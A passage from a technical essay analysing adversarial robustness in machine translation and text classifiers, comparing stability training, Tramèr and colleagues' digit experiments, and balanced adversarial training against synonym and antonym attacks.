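Such a model gives the user a useful warning, but its refusals are weak evidence of understanding. It is even more stable than before, since many unrelated sources now share one translation, "This sentence is not correct." The reader can't tell whether that output is a refusal or a correct translation of a source with that meaning. Spotting noise also wouldn't help with the readable sentences that commercial systems got wrong, because they contain no stray punctuation to detect.

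Refusal also harms users when the model mistakes genuine sentences for noise. Suppose one input in a thousand is nonsense, and the model refuses all of those and 1% of genuine sentences. There would then be about ten unjustified refusals for every justified one, each leaving a user with no translation. People who write in a second language or post in a hurry would presumably suffer most, and they benefit most from a system that repairs mistakes.

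The clean translations in the supplementary material give some reason to worry that the defences also reduce ordinary translation quality, but the examples use different sentences for each model, so they do not show that the defences caused the errors. A model trained with learn to deal translated "it is in obvious distress" as "es ist offensichtlich unscharf" ("it is obviously blurred"). One trained with learn to ignore translated "It will remain in very fundamental respects very different" as "Elle restera très différentes", which drops a phrase and has a grammatical error. The undefended French model also made an error, translating "delightful creative scraps" as the French for "an incredible creative scribble".

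### Training for stability

Most work on robust translation pushes in the opposite direction, because it aims to make outputs change less. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym and found that 69.74% of the translations changed. Their remedy, adversarial stability training, adds two terms to the usual loss. For a source $x$, its human translation $y$ and a perturbed copy $x'$, it minimises

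$$L_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{inv}}(x, x') + \beta\, L_{\text{noisy}}(x', y).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second uses an extra network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors for clean sentences from those for perturbed ones. The encoder, in turn, learns to make them indistinguishable. By the end of training, the discriminator's accuracy was close to chance. The third term is $-\log P(y \mid x')$, which trains the model to also produce the original translation from the perturbed source. Both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, were 1.

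Cheng and colleagues perturbed sentences in two ways. One adds a little random noise to every word's embedding. The other replaces about a fifth of the words, choosing a new word $w$ for the old word $x_i$ with probability

$$P(w \mid x_i) \propto e^{\cos(E(x_i),\, E(w))},$$

where the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, from −1 to 1. They intended this rule to favour words with similar meanings, but taken literally it hardly does. The most similar word possible is only $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the least similar one, and there are tens of thousands of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, 20 close relatives at a cosine of 0.9 and all other words at 0, the chance of drawing a relative is

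$$\frac{20 \times e^{0.9}}{20 \times e^{0.9} + 29{,}980} \approx 0.16\%.$$

Unless the program first narrowed the list of candidates, the third term therefore trained the model to keep its translation after a fifth of the source had been replaced with more or less random words, which is close to training it to be over-stable.

One of their own tests fits this reading. They replaced words at random in Chinese sentences and compared the English output of recurrent networks with the human translation of the unedited sentence. The figures are BLEU scores.

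| Training | No words replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | Share of score kept after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 37.21 | 27.43 | 21.03 | 51% |
| Stability, noise on embeddings | 44.44 | 40.04 | 30.54 | 24.57 | 55% |
| Stability, replaced words | 43.57 | 40.53 | 35.19 | 30.42 | 70% |

Cheng and colleagues treat a high score in the right-hand columns as robustness. But the source has changed, so a translator who rendered the new words faithfully would also lose points. The English sentences in the training data average about 28 words, so changing five words leaves about 82% untouched. BLEU averages over runs of one to four words, so a faithful translation would keep roughly $0.82^{2.5} \approx 0.61$ of its score.

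The ordinary model keeps less than 61%, which suggests that the replacements also damaged the translation of unchanged words. The model trained on replaced words keeps more than 61%, as it would if it sometimes translated words that were no longer in the source. The 61% figure is too rough to confirm either explanation, because it would be 68% for 35-word sentences. Still, the gap between the last two rows is hard to explain by general quality, since the model trained with noise on its embeddings scored higher on clean text but kept much less after heavy replacement.

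Developers have a good reason to train for stability, because it also improves ordinary translations. The better of the two methods added about 3 BLEU points on the Chinese validation set, 1.2 from English into German, and 0.7 from English into French on TED talks. Most of the gain from replaced words came from the third term, which raised the score from 41.38 to 42.93 without the discriminator. Researchers have also applied the idea to Transformers. Google's post *Robust Neural Machine Translation* describes a method that picks words at random, replaces each with whichever similar word is most likely to cause an error, and trains the model on the result.

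### How a tolerance can absorb a change of meaning

All such methods need a way to measure how small an edit is, and problems arise when that measure doesn't match differences in meaning. Suppose that, in the model's vector space, "The trial begins in May" is 0.30 away from "The trial starts in May" but only 0.10 away from "The trial begins in March", because the names of months occur in much the same contexts. Training makes the model give the same output for every sentence within a certain distance, so any distance large enough to include the sentence with "starts" also includes the one with "March".

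| Tolerance | "starts in May" (0.30) | "begins in March" (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | translation may go wrong | model can translate "March" |
| 0.20 | translation may go wrong | translation still says May |
| 0.35 | translation is safe | translation still says May |

No tolerance gets both sentences right, because the harmless edit is further away than the harmful one. The middle setting gets both wrong.

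The alternative is to treat the two kinds of edit differently. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, do this for text classifiers with a loss that has the form

$$L_{\text{true}}(x, y) + a\, d(x, x_{\text{same}}) + b\, \max\bigl(0,\; m - d(x, x_{\text{diff}})\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's vectors for two inputs, $x_{\text{same}}$ is an edit that keeps the meaning, and $x_{\text{diff}}$ is one that changes it. The second term pulls $x_{\text{same}}$ toward the original, and the third pushes $x_{\text{diff}}$ away until it is at least $m$ from the original. With $a = b = m = 1$, the two edits of the trial sentence add $0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20$ to the loss. If training reduces the distance for the "starts" edit to 0.05 and increases the distance for the "March" edit to 0.90, they add only 0.15. Stability training has no equivalent of the third term.

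### Evidence from images

Tramèr and colleagues proved that the mismatch in the trial example has no simple fix. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They show that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by copying the label of the nearest known picture. The corresponding distance for sentences would have to rank edits by how much they change the meaning, which is most of what a translation model is supposed to learn.

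They then measured the trade-off on handwritten digits. A program altered 100 test images for each kind of perturbation, and 40 people labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits. The results cover only the altered images that people gave a new label. When the program had altered a small number of pixels, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 80% of these images, while five networks built to resist small perturbations agreed on 27% to 58%. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary network agreed on 51% and the resistant networks on 8% to 27%. Each percentage is based on a few dozen images, but the resistant networks did worse than the ordinary one in every comparison.

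One network had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 altered images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered versions only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer even where people would change theirs.

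The larger the perturbations used in training, the more often a network missed a real change, and even small ones did some harm. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network. The usual test score doesn't reflect any of this, because the test set contains no altered digits. Similarly, BLEU on clean sentences doesn't measure whether a translation model misses real changes to the source.

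### Evidence from text classifiers

Chen, Ji and Evans looked for the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa. They used MNLI and QQP, a set of Quora question pairs that the model labels as duplicates or not. One attack replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The other replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the answer stays the same. For example, BERT was 92.2% confident that "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" duplicated a similar question, and 97.6% confident after the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness".

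The table gives the results for BERT. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, and A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training. The last row shows the version of balanced training that did best against antonyms. This version requires the harmful edit to be further away than the harmless one by a fixed margin.

| Training | MNLI: accuracy | MNLI: synonym attack | MNLI: antonym attack | QQP: accuracy | QQP: synonym attack | QQP: antonym attack |
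|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much harder to disturb with synonyms but 5 or 6 points easier to fool with antonyms. On MNLI, it made RoBERTa 11 points easier to fool with antonyms.

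Chen and colleagues describe both A2T and SAFER as more vulnerable to antonyms, but the results for A2T are mixed. On BERT, A2T cut the success of synonym attacks by about a third or more, and antonym attacks also succeeded slightly less often on MNLI and considerably less often on QQP. On RoBERTa, antonym attacks succeeded 1 or 2 percentage points more often than after ordinary training. Training can evidently add some resistance to harmless edits with little or no added vulnerability to antonyms, and the trade-off may only appear when training goes further. The trade-off also depends on the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

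Balanced training beat ordinary training on both attacks with almost no change in accuracy. Its price was weaker protection against synonyms than SAFER gave.

The improvement may be narrower than it appears, because the training and the test both used one-word antonym swaps. A model could learn to change its answer whenever it meets an opposite, which is sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which implies that some outdoor activity would be good. The sentence still implies this if "great" becomes "bad". The attack counts every unchanged answer as a success, so a model that wrongly changed its answer here would get a better score.

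### Applying balanced training to translation

Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from work on images and classifiers. In translation, the evidence comes from the replacement test by Cheng and colleagues, who were not looking for the trade-off. None of these studies tested both stability training and an invariance-based attack on the same translation model.

Balanced training would suit translation in one respect, since the loss term that pushes the vectors for two sentences apart doesn't need a correct translation of the edited sentence. But it would have the same weakness as learn to deal, because moving the vectors for "May" and "March" apart lets the decoder distinguish them without teaching it which German month to write.

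For readable edits, the main obstacle is expense. A translator can translate "The trial begins in March" as easily as the original, and ordinary training on both sentences with their translations would teach the model the difference. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar project by Kaushik and others, in which people changed a document as little as possible while altering its meaning. A collection of such original and edited texts, with human translations, would give the model correct translations to learn from, which neither defence in *Ignorance is Bliss* could do for nonsense.
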